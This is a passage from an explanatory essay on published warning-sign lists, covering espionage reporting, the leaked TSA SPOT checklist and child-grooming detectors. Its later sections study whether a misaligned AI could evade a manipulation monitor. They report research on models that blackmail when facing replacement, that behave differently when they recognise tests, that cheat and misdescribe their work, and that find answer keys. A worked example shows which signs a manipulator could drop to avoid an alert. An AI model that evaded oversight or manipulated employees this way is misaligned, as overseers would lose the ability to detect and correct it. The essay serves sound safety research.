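| Period | Reports | What officials made of them |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2014 | 34,213 | 989 possible collectors of information to investigate |
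| Fiscal 2021 | nearly 24,000 | "thousands" of incidents of concern |
| Fiscal 2022 | over 26,000 | not given |
| A more recent year | over 32,000 | 3,000 to 4,000 considered serious |

An official quoted in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* gives slightly different figures, with 30,000 contacts a year yielding 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports. By the two officials' figures, between 9% and 17% of reports are worth pursuing. That is far higher than in the earlier grooming example, where one alert in 500 was correct, probably because people discard many innocent contacts before they report anything. But "serious" and "credible" are the agency's own judgements, and neither means that anyone proved espionage.

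The totals are an even weaker measure of how many spies the system finds. Reports fell by about 30% between fiscal 2014 and fiscal 2021. Foreign services may have made fewer approaches, contractors may have grown tired of reporting them, or the agency may have changed how it counted. A rise is just as ambiguous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contractors receive 50,000 approaches one year and report half of them, then receive 100,000 the next year and report 30%. Reports rise from 25,000 to 30,000 even though contractors report a smaller share of the approaches.

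DCSA's percentages by method also depend on what staff have been trained to notice. An approach that matches nothing on the list goes unreported, and a campaign about résumés will probably raise the share of reports about résumés even if foreign services send no more of them.

Security staff could get a better measure by sending employees realistic fake offers and counting how many they report, as many companies already do with fake phishing emails. They would then know how many approaches employees had received. But they would model the fakes on recruiters who had been noticed, so they would learn little about the ones who hadn't.

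### Measuring a campaign by its audience

Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) ran into the same difficulty with a campaign against fake profiles on professional networking sites. CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021) reports that the campaign reached more than 450,000 civil servants in the first weeks after its launch that April. Press coverage increased the number of visitors to its website by 3,630% compared with a month earlier and led to over 1,100 downloads of its videos in a day. The staff were especially pleased that a television comedy quiz had made fun of them. A short run of LinkedIn advertisements got more than 85,000 views.

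All of these figures measure attention. The percentage is also hard to interpret without the starting number, since it could mean a rise from 100 visitors to 3,730 or from 10,000 to 373,000. CPNI didn't say how many people recognised a fake profile, refused an offer or reported one, though it was writing too early to have much data on this. It knew that attention wasn't enough, since in the same year it published *Has It Worked?* (2021), a guide for employers on evaluating their own security campaigns.

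Asking people what they learned gets a little closer. Anglia Ruskin University's *Talk about awkward* reports on a different campaign with a similar name, Think Before You Share, in which the Internet Watch Foundation warned teenagers about sharing images of themselves. The campaign helped them understand the risks, according to 88% of participants, and 89% of the teenagers agreed it would make them think before sharing an image in future. These are intentions, and people don't always act on what they understand, as the case of former CIA officer Kevin Mallory showed.

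### The case for secrecy

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg collected the usual arguments for secrecy before criticising them. William Stuntz, for example, wrote that most criminals aren't very bright, but the most dangerous terrorists are, and they will use whatever information they have. He thought there was "something deeply crazy" about publicly debating how to catch people who were listening to the debate.

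American law partly reflects this argument. Exemption 7(E) of the Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold guidelines for investigations if publishing them "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". The head of the FBI's tracking technology unit has also sworn that discussing the bureau's phone-tracking equipment in court would help suspects develop countermeasures.

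The Internal Revenue Service keeps secret both the formula that selects tax returns for audit and the score it gives each taxpayer, and judges have supported this secrecy. Legal scholar Tal Zarsky explains that publishing the criteria could increase cheating even if nobody learned to disguise a suspicious return, because people who didn't meet the criteria would discover they were safe and start to cheat. By the same reasoning, a published list of espionage signs shows a spy which methods the agency hasn't thought of.

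Stuntz's argument is strongest when the watchers are few and the adversary is capable and patient. It is much weaker for signs of grooming, because parents can't use a list kept from them.

### The airport checklist

A leak in 2015 exposed a list of warning signs that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had tried to keep secret. In its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme, officers watched airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers who met certain criteria got a closer search. If they then showed further signs, or officers found something like a suspected false document, the officers called the police.

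The Intercept (2015) obtained the checklist from a source who was worried about the programme's quality. Fidgeting, whistling and sweaty palms were worth one point each, a cold stare or rigid posture two, and an apparent disguise three. Officers subtracted two points for apparent married couples over 55. They also noted unusual belongings, such as almanacs or a large number of prepaid phones. The TSA declined to comment on the criteria but said that no single behaviour was enough for a referral.

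Sixteen months before the leak, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already questioned whether the signs worked. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) considered four reviews covering more than 400 studies and found that people who judge deception from behaviour do the same as or slightly better than chance (54% correct, according to the report's summary). Of the 25 SPOT officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective. Referral rates also varied significantly between airports. By then the TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme and had around 3,000 officers at 176 airports.

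A 2011 study by the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, found that SPOT identified more high-risk passengers, such as people carrying false documents, than random selection did. GAO considered the study inconclusive. The officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random, which could have affected how they treated them. The study also began with 24 airports and added 18 others more than seven months later, so seasonal changes in who was flying could have distorted the comparison.

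### What the leak could have cost

Leaking an indicator list can't prevent more detections than the list was producing. If people judge both liars and truth-tellers correctly 54% of the time, they call 54% of liars and 46% of truth-tellers deceptive, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If officers using a checklist with that ratio refer 1% of ordinary passengers for a closer search, they would refer about 1.2% of attackers. If every attacker then read the leaked checklist and hid every sign on it, the programme would miss about 1.2 more attackers in every 100, compared with 20 more for a checklist with a likelihood ratio of 20.

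This calculation assumes that the 54% figure applies to SPOT, but the figure comes from research on judging lies in general, not from airport officers using this checklist. GAO found that the programme was unproven, not that it was useless. If the 2011 study was roughly right despite its flaws, the leak could have done more damage.

How much the leaked checklist would help an attacker also depends on the sign. He can easily leave an almanac at home or arrive on time for his flight. Trembling and sweating are harder to control, so the checklist would help him less with those. The effect of the leak is almost impossible to measure directly because attackers are so rare among passengers. An estimated 1.3 billion people went through the checkpoints at SPOT airports in fiscal 2011 and 2012.

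The leak also had the benefit of letting outsiders examine the checklist and see how many points an ordinary nervous traveller might collect. GAO had published its verdict but left out details of the signs because the government considered them sensitive. A former manager of SPOT officers told The Intercept that virtually every passenger would show several of the behaviours. A week earlier, the American Civil Liberties Union had sued the TSA for records that included the scientific justification for the programme.

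GAO's audit shows that a list can be tested without being published if an independent body can see it. But an audit doesn't guarantee change. The department rejected GAO's advice to limit the programme's funding, and the programme was still running when the checklist leaked, according to Government Executive's *This Is How TSA Decides if You Might Be Acting Like a Terrorist* (2015). The programme's backers called it an essential layer of airport security.

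### How much disclosure helps a cheat

Cofone and Strandburg argue that officials and companies exaggerate the danger of disclosure. They count behaviour as gaming only if it gets someone a better decision without making them more deserving of it. Someone who starts paying debts on time after learning what lenders look for has become a better borrower, so the lender loses nothing.

Even a person who wants to cheat may be unable to use what he learns. Some features can't be changed, and others are impractical to change. Suppose investigators look for passengers who buy plane tickets with cash at the last minute because drug smugglers often do. A smuggler could book two weeks ahead by credit card, but this leaves a record, and his suppliers may not give him two weeks' notice. If software combines many features in complicated ways, he would also have to change several of them together without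 knowing which changes matter.

Cofone and Strandburg therefore think that decision-makers can often publish the features they use while keeping secret how much each one counts. Their example is Canadian banks, which disclose how they assess mortgage risk. The banks consider factors such as income, employment and savings, which are hard to fake, and Cofone and Strandburg see no sign that applicants are gaming the assessment.

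Some of this applies well to warning signs. A coach who stays out of closed rooms with children because he fears a report has fewer opportunities to abuse them, so his response to the list does some good whatever his motive. The polygraph supports Cofone and Strandburg's argument more strongly than they realised. They say people can reportedly learn to control their reactions with fairly little effort, but in the laboratory experiments reading alone made no detectable difference.

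The best reply to Cofone and Strandburg is that hiding the weights protects a warning list much less than it protects a credit score. A borrower may not know whether opening another account will raise or lower his score. Every sign on a warning list counts against the person who shows it, so he can drop any he can easily do without, even if he doesn't know its weight. Learning the criteria alone was enough for the liars in Vrij, Kneller and Mann's experiment.

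The complexity argument is also weaker here. One sign on the Department of Defense's list is enough to require a report, so there is no formula to work out. Cofone and Strandburg themselves treat law enforcement as a special case, because offenders can move to places where nobody is checking. Borrowers can seldom do this, since they need the lender to assess them.

Gaming can also do harm when it fails, because the moves and countermoves take time, effort and resources, as Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky point out in *The Algorithm Game*. An agency that publishes its list may have to keep revising it and retraining everyone who uses it.

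Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, also argue that decision-makers' worries about gaming and trade secrets can mask a self-interested preference for secrecy. They propose basing the duty to disclose on the accuracy of a system's indirect measures and the pattern of its errors. SPOT would have been a good candidate for disclosure under this test, since its accuracy was in doubt and its referral rates differed widely between airports.

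### Public signs, private triggers

Many agencies, including the Department of Defense, compromise by publishing the warning signs but not what happens after someone reports them. This secrecy mainly protects the signs that an adversary can't easily drop.

Suppose a monitor issues a warning when four of six listed signs appear. A recruiter can easily avoid three of them, but his plan requires the other three, which are paying the target, moving to private messages and asking for secrets. If he knows the threshold is four, he can keep all three without triggering a warning. If he doesn't know the threshold, each one is a risk, and he may give up part of his plan to reduce it. In either case, he drops the three signs he can easily avoid, because the list is public.

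This arrangement harms innocent people, because an employee reported by a colleague can't tell how much suspicion the report creates or argue that the trigger is too low. Keeping triggers private can also hide inconsistency between offices. GAO found such inconsistency at airports only because it had access to the TSA's data.

### Sharing alerts between companies

Companies can also keep their signs private but share what they find. NSPCC's *Tools to combat online harms* (2025), which the charity commissioned from the consultancy PUBLIC, recommends this because groomers often move between platforms to evade detection or offend again. PUBLIC reviewed the literature and consulted 25 experts. The report also suggests a repository of grooming indicators to train software that would warn users about unsafe messages. A shared repository would be harder to keep secret than one company's list, and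 a leak would affect every company that used it.

The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, announced a sharing programme called Lantern in November 2023. Its first members included Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox and Snap. When one company finds an account breaking its rules on child sexual abuse, it can pass on details such as an email address, a username or words used in grooming. Other members can then look for the same person on their own services. The Tech Coalition gave the same reason as the NSPCC, that offenders use several services and each company sees only part of what they do.

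During the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses with Meta, which investigated and removed more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. This shows that one company's information can lead another to accounts it had missed. But the number of people involved may be smaller, because one person can have many accounts, and links from a file-hosting service suggest that they were sharing images rather than grooming children. We also can't tell from the figure how many removals were mistakes.

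Lantern helps most when at least one company has already caught the offender, so it would do little to help catch the groomer in the earlier example, who spreads his warning signs across three services.

Sharing can also spread errors. If one in 20 shared accounts belonged to an innocent person (an invented figure), every 1,000 accounts a company shared could bring 50 innocent people under suspicion on services where they had done nothing unusual. The Tech Coalition says that a signal is a clue for further investigation, not proof of abuse. That protects people only if the company receiving the signal investigates. Even then, a moderator who knows that another company has flagged someone may read an ambiguous chat less generously.

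### Releasing the detector

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, went further in August 2025 by releasing the code of Sentinel, software that looks for early signs of grooming in chat, so that other platforms could use and improve it. Vogt and colleagues had advised companies against releasing detectors separately, because an offender with a copy could practise evading it.

Sentinel compares a user's messages with examples of ordinary chat and examples of messages that broke Roblox's child safety rules. It tracks whether the user's messages become more like the rule-breaking examples over time, so it can respond to a pattern even when no single message would justify an alert. Human analysts then review flagged users.

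The software's behaviour therefore depends on the examples as well as the code. An offender who downloads Sentinel and supplies his own examples can study the method, but his copy won't necessarily give the same results as the one Roblox runs. Practising on it would still help him if his examples resembled Roblox's. The release is similar to publishing a list of indicators while keeping the trigger private, except that outsiders also get working software to experiment with.

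Roblox says Sentinel helped it send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation attempts to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025. As with the contractors' reports, the total doesn't show how many attempts the company missed or how many of the 1,200 proved real. It also leaves out the users whom Sentinel flagged and analysts cleared after reading their private messages.

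## Tests of AI models: does having read the lists defeat a monitor?

AI companies use their own models for internal work, and a misaligned model (one pursuing goals that its developers and users don't share) might try to manipulate the employees it works with. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, describe models that bribe or blackmail someone, or slowly earn a research team's trust and then ask for wider access to the company's systems. They want companies to address this threat in a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). A company could argue that a monitor reading the conversations would notice the attempt before it succeeded.

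The obvious objection is that the model has read the monitor's list. Dassanayake and colleagues think training data probably includes the literature on recruiting spies, including MICE (the motives of money, ideology, coercion and ego). They don't measure what any model remembers, but the assumption is reasonable because so much of this material is public.

No published test seems to have given a model the indicators of espionage or grooming and measured whether it then evaded a monitor built on them. The closest is *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), in which AI agents tried to manipulate simulated users. Agents that first planned their approach drew on known psychological techniques, scored lower on measures of manipulation and got more compliance. But the test compared planning with not planning, so it doesn't show how knowing the measures would have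 affected the results.

Without a direct test, it helps to break the objection into steps. For a model to defeat a monitor because it has read the list, it must:

1. recall the list when it matters;
2. infer that a monitor is using it;
3. have a motive to evade;
4. change its conduct accordingly;
5. still achieve its aim;
6. avoid leaving new signs.

If a model had an 80% chance of succeeding at each step after completing the earlier ones, it would complete all six about 26% of the time. This is limited reassurance because nobody knows the real probabilities, a more capable model would probably be better at most of the steps at once, and a model that talks to thousands of people can try more than once.

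### From reading to acting

Models can act on facts that appeared only in their training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on text about a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

That prompt pointed the model to the right fact. A model facing a monitor would have to work out for itself which of the many things it has read applies. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested for this kind of inference and found evidence of it for one of three fictional chatbots and one of two models. Newer models may do better.

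In a larger experiment, a model applied what it had read unevenly. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained the publicly available model Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. The trained model applied the rule to itself, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and whether to add the symbol. Further training removed most of that reasoning and reinforced the use of the symbol.

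The table shows how often the final model added the symbol when its prompt said that it belonged to the family.

| Task | No mention of a test | Prompt says it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Conversations from real users (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Harmful tasks using software tools (AgentHarm) | 0.0% | 6.3% |
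| Workplace scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave (Agentic Misalignment) | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The model could describe the rule when asked, but it almost never followed the rule on the tasks in the last two rows, which are the closest to an office assistant's work. Donnelly and colleagues point out that those tasks look very different from the question-and-answer prompts in its further training. Published warning signs should be even harder to apply, because they make up a tiny part of a model's training data and describe what human spies and groomers do, not what a model should do. A larger model might be better at applying what it learned in training to different tasks.

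A model that can search the web doesn't need to remember the list. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts one incident that the AI company Anthropic reported in March 2026. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a published test of web research. The model inferred from the oddly specific questions which test they came from, then found the answer key and used it. But a model that searched for a list of manipulation signs while working for an employee would leave a record of the search in its activity log.

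Having the list in its instructions seems to help a model a great deal. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI agent that correctly identified decoy computer systems in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the clues, and in 19% when they didn't. The 19% is a better guide to how well a model would do if it had only seen similar material in training.

### Working out what is being watched

Far more research has examined whether models can recognise tests than whether they can recognise monitors. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell the two kinds apart. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three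 American companies scored higher than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly the American level within a few months.

Even with a score as high as 0.89, a model that misbehaves only outside tests would make many mistakes. If its ratings for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off sorts about 81% of records correctly, so the model would mistake about one test in five for real use. Over 20 independent tests, it would almost certainly misjudge at least one. It could wait for stronger evidence that nobody was testing it, but then it would miss more real opportunities to misbehave.

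Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's attempt to detect this recognition inside a model. Anthropic found signs of it in about 26% of problems in one coding test, 16% of a test involving destructive code, and under 1% of real conversations.

Recognising a test is also different from recognising a monitor, because a monitor watches real use, and an ordinary conversation may contain no sign that software is reading it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports the company's warning that its models may understand its oversight better than its researchers believe.

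A model could also assume that it is always monitored, instead of trying to infer when it is. It would then have to avoid the signs in every conversation, even unmonitored ones, and could never safely make the request that would most advance its goal.

A model that knows it is being observed can still be wrong about what the observer wants. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen's study of six models, published that November. They compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of cases in the test, compared with 5% to 24% in real use.

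All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The two kinds of attempt may have differed in other ways, and the test situations only approximately matched real ones. But the gap suggests that a model acting on the wrong list could draw more attention than one that had never thought about monitoring.

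### Motive and change of conduct

Some models have acted against people's interests in simulations. Dassanayake and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. The scenarios gave the model a motive and an opportunity, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would do this in actual use. Anthropic has also released many newer models since then. A model doesn't need goals of its own if a person supplies the motive by instructing it to win someone's trust.

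Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work published in September 2025 in which OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research intervened in models' reasoning. The models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they introduced it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, which found that suppressing this awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some cases. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's safety report on that model, known as a system card, which describes only "modest increases" in certain forms of misbehaviour.

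*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises similarly conflicting findings. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that adding or removing awareness of being tested had little effect on the answers of several publicly available models. Aranguri and Bloom found that this awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test.

Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment that bears more directly on published lists. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents about how safety tests are designed. This training was enough to make the models score safer on such tests, even when their reasoning never mentioned a test.

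Nearly all of these studies measure whether a model stops misbehaving when it thinks someone is watching. Evading a monitor is different because the model has to keep misbehaving while showing fewer signs of it. A monitor that makes a model behave well is working, at least as long as the model believes it is being monitored.

In an informal test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task in which models often cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7% of attempts, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). In other tasks, Fable 5.2 came close to evasion, describing its solutions inaccurately but plausibly enough that peralice at first thought the automatic graders had flagged it by mistake. But peralice spent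 only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

### Persuading without the listed signs

The evidence for AI's ability is strongest at the fifth step. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a person.

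The models shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The models seem to have won by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the average number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group of persuaders was. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. The lists of recruitment signs don't include supplying a lot of information, so a model could drop flattery and keep its most effective method.

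A model might also be able to stop asking about people's private lives. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study that found messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects. If the second is right, a model would lose little persuasive power by not asking.

However, changing someone's view of a policy is much easier than persuading them to break a rule at work. The fourth experiment came slightly closer to testing that kind of persuasion by measuring what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence. Participants gave up real money, but donating didn't put them at risk of losing a job or going to prison.

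Participants in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) said that romance scam syndicates leave the final request for a large sum to their most skilled staff, because a mistake could waste weeks of grooming. The researchers' simulation didn't cover that request. They tested an AI agent on the earlier stage, building emotional trust with volunteers over WhatsApp.

Pacing would also make an AI persuader less effective. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to messages of human length and speed, the models lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect and did no better than debaters who had received eight hours of coaching. A model posing as a human recruiter might have to accept this loss, because a 300-word reply in under a second would look odd, but an office assistant wouldn't, because people expect it to write quickly.

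The effects also fade. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable. A model that spread its approach over months would therefore have to keep renewing its influence, and each new conversation would give the monitor more to read. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

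### Signs the lists don't mention

A model that avoids the listed signs may show others. In the simulated manipulation study, an extra round of conversation made planned manipulation more effective, but it also made the agents easier to detect, because their average manipulation score rose from 5.59 in the first round to 6.57 in the second.

The donation experiment produced a similar hint. Participants rated the AI 12.6 points higher than the canvassers on questions about escalating commitment, which means getting a small commitment and then building on it. Spy recruiters escalate in much the same way. But participants rated the AI higher on every technique in the questionnaire, so the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

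Models also have recognisable styles. Li and colleagues found that every model acting as a judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. Which model had written a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in the judgements. A little like the Soviet officers' habit of saluting in civilian clothes, a model's style could expose an AI pretending to be human. But a model has the same style when it is helpful as when it is manipulative, so its style wouldn't show which office assistant is dangerous.

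A monitor can also fail to recognise signs that nobody is hiding. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), researchers built an agent that drew on a list of 17 manipulative tactics. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of its replies, and their agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's labels agreed with theirs at 0.01 to 0.11, barely better than chance. A monitor that relied on the model's labels would miss manipulation whether or not the manipulator had read the list.

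The researchers then took the tactics from the agent's written plan, and nobody in their first study rejected a label. An AI company may likewise be able to read a model's reasoning, whereas counterintelligence officers can rarely read a recruiter's thoughts. But reading the reasoning works only if it mentions what the model is doing.

A model may recognise a test even if its reasoning never mentions one. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked afterwards whether an exchange had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. However, Anthropic says that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly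 more often than previous models.

Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues tried three ways of using their model's internal activity to predict whether it would add its symbol. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the best version of each typically scored between 0.63 and 0.72.

### Practice against the monitor

None of the guilty men who had only read Rovner's booklet beat the polygraph. Training can give a model practice with feedback, which the booklet could not.

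Suppose a developer runs a monitor during training and lowers the model's reward each time the monitor raises an alert. The training then favours any conduct that raises fewer alerts. The model can achieve this by behaving well or by hiding its misconduct, and the developer can't tell from the alerts which it has learned. The model can learn to hide without having read the list, and it may even learn to avoid signs that the monitor's designers never wrote down.

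*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that training by reward can amplify a model's tendency to behave differently depending on oversight. In the work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training against covert behaviour reduced it, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

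A deployed model usually gets much less feedback, because alerts can go to a reviewer without the model seeing them, and many systems start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. But if the company trains its next model on those alerts, that model does get the feedback. A monitor that works against a model that has only read the list may fail against a model trained on the monitor's alerts.

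Keeping a second monitor out of training would help most if it measured different conduct from the first. Otherwise, training against the first monitor could also help the model evade the second, as coaching on one list helped liars against another in Vrij and colleagues' experiment.

### How AI differs from spies and groomers

An AI system has none of the leave, pay and career records that exposed intelligence officers. Researchers have measured only some of the other differences that determine whether it is harder to catch overall.

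| Difference from a human adversary | Who benefits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No payroll, postings or military habits | AI | Argued |
| Supplies more information, faster | AI | Measured, for opinions and small donations |
| Runs many conversations at once | Either | Argued |
| The company can keep the whole conversation | Monitor | Argued |
| May be unable to move to another service | Monitor | Argued |
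| The company may be able to read its reasoning | Monitor | Measured in part; the reasoning can leave things out |

Running many copies of a model could help either the model or the monitor. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of noticing each attempt, and copies of a model try to manipulate 500 employees. If the chances are independent, the monitor is more than 99% likely to notice at least one attempt. But copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so the monitor may miss them all for the same reason. In that case, its chance of noticing any of the 500 attempts could be close to 1%.

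Detecting one AI is more useful than detecting one spy, though. A company that catches one copy of a model can search its records for the same pattern and withdraw the model everywhere, which the FBI could not do after arresting one Soviet illegal.

The monitor's greatest advantage is probably that the company controls the conversation. An assistant that exists only inside one company's software can't spread warning signs across several services as a groomer can, and the company can count those signs over months if it accepts more false alarms. The advantage shrinks if the assistant can send email or use the web, or if it persuades the employee to act where the company keeps no record.

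A company loses this advantage entirely when someone else is using the AI. A criminal who uses a model to write to children or job seekers can work at the model's speed and still change services as easily as any other groomer or recruiter. The monitor may then see only fragments of the conversation.

### One invented monitor, indicator by indicator

Suppose a company's monitor reads each employee's whole history with an AI assistant and raises an alert when at least three of six signs appear. The percentages below are invented, and the signs appear independently.

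| Indicator | Manipulative histories | Ordinary histories | What the model loses by dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 60% | 20% | Almost nothing, if information persuades as well |
| Questions about debts or other private troubles | 50% | 10% | Perhaps little; studies of personalisation disagree |
| Asking the employee to keep something quiet | 40% | 1% | Some protection, since the employee may tell a colleague |
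| Suggesting that they continue elsewhere | 10% | 1% | Little, if the model has nowhere else to go |
| Requests that grow step by step | 60% | 6% | A lot, since people can more easily refuse a large first request |
| Requests for access that the task doesn't need | 90% | 3% | The aim itself |

If the model doesn't try to evade detection, the monitor catches 71% of manipulative histories and wrongly flags 0.3% of ordinary ones. If the model drops flattery and personal questions, the catch rate falls to 27%. If it also stops asking for secrecy and suggesting a move, the monitor never catches it, because it can then show at most two signs, the two that matter most to its plan.

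The company could instead raise an alert whenever the last two signs appear together. That rule catches only 54% of manipulative histories, but the rate stays the same after the model has dropped the other four signs. It also wrongly flags about 18 employees in a company of 10,000, compared with 31 under the first rule.

The model could still get past the second rule by making one large request with no build-up, but the employee would be more likely to refuse or report it. A cleverer model would make the access look necessary. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine an assistant that presents its requests for wider access as a way to speed up safety research. The indicator is hard to avoid only if the monitor can judge what access the task needs without relying on the model's explanation. That judgement would be easier if people had already listed the permissions each project requires.

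### What a safety case can claim

If the company tests the first rule on a model that isn't trying to evade it and gets the 71% catch rate, it could report that result in its safety case. But it couldn't assume the same rate for a model that has read the list, let alone for one trained against the monitor. It would need to test each kind of model separately, because the same monitor could do well against the first and fail completely against the last.

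The company also has to ask whether the model behaves the same way in a test as at work. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as

ED = *P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>,

where *P*<sub>T</sub> is how often a behaviour occurs in tests and *P*<sub>D</sub> is how often it occurs in real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the company's limit for real use is 10%. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in real use, so it is well over the limit despite passing the test.

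A single average can't show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. If the two settings count equally, a model that always misbehaves in tests and never in real use scores 50%, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. Models can also do worse in either setting. The six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in the test than in real use, so a company that assumed every model behaves better in tests would have misjudged them.

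Knowing how often a model recognises tests isn't enough to estimate the differential. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated judge concluded that the model's awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that the card contains little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

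A company could instead argue that its model can't manipulate anyone, so the monitor doesn't matter. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest an example standard of 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting this standard would take about 4,600 attempts per task even if the model never succeeded, and the attempts need human participants to be realistic. All 18,978 conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues would be enough for about four tasks.
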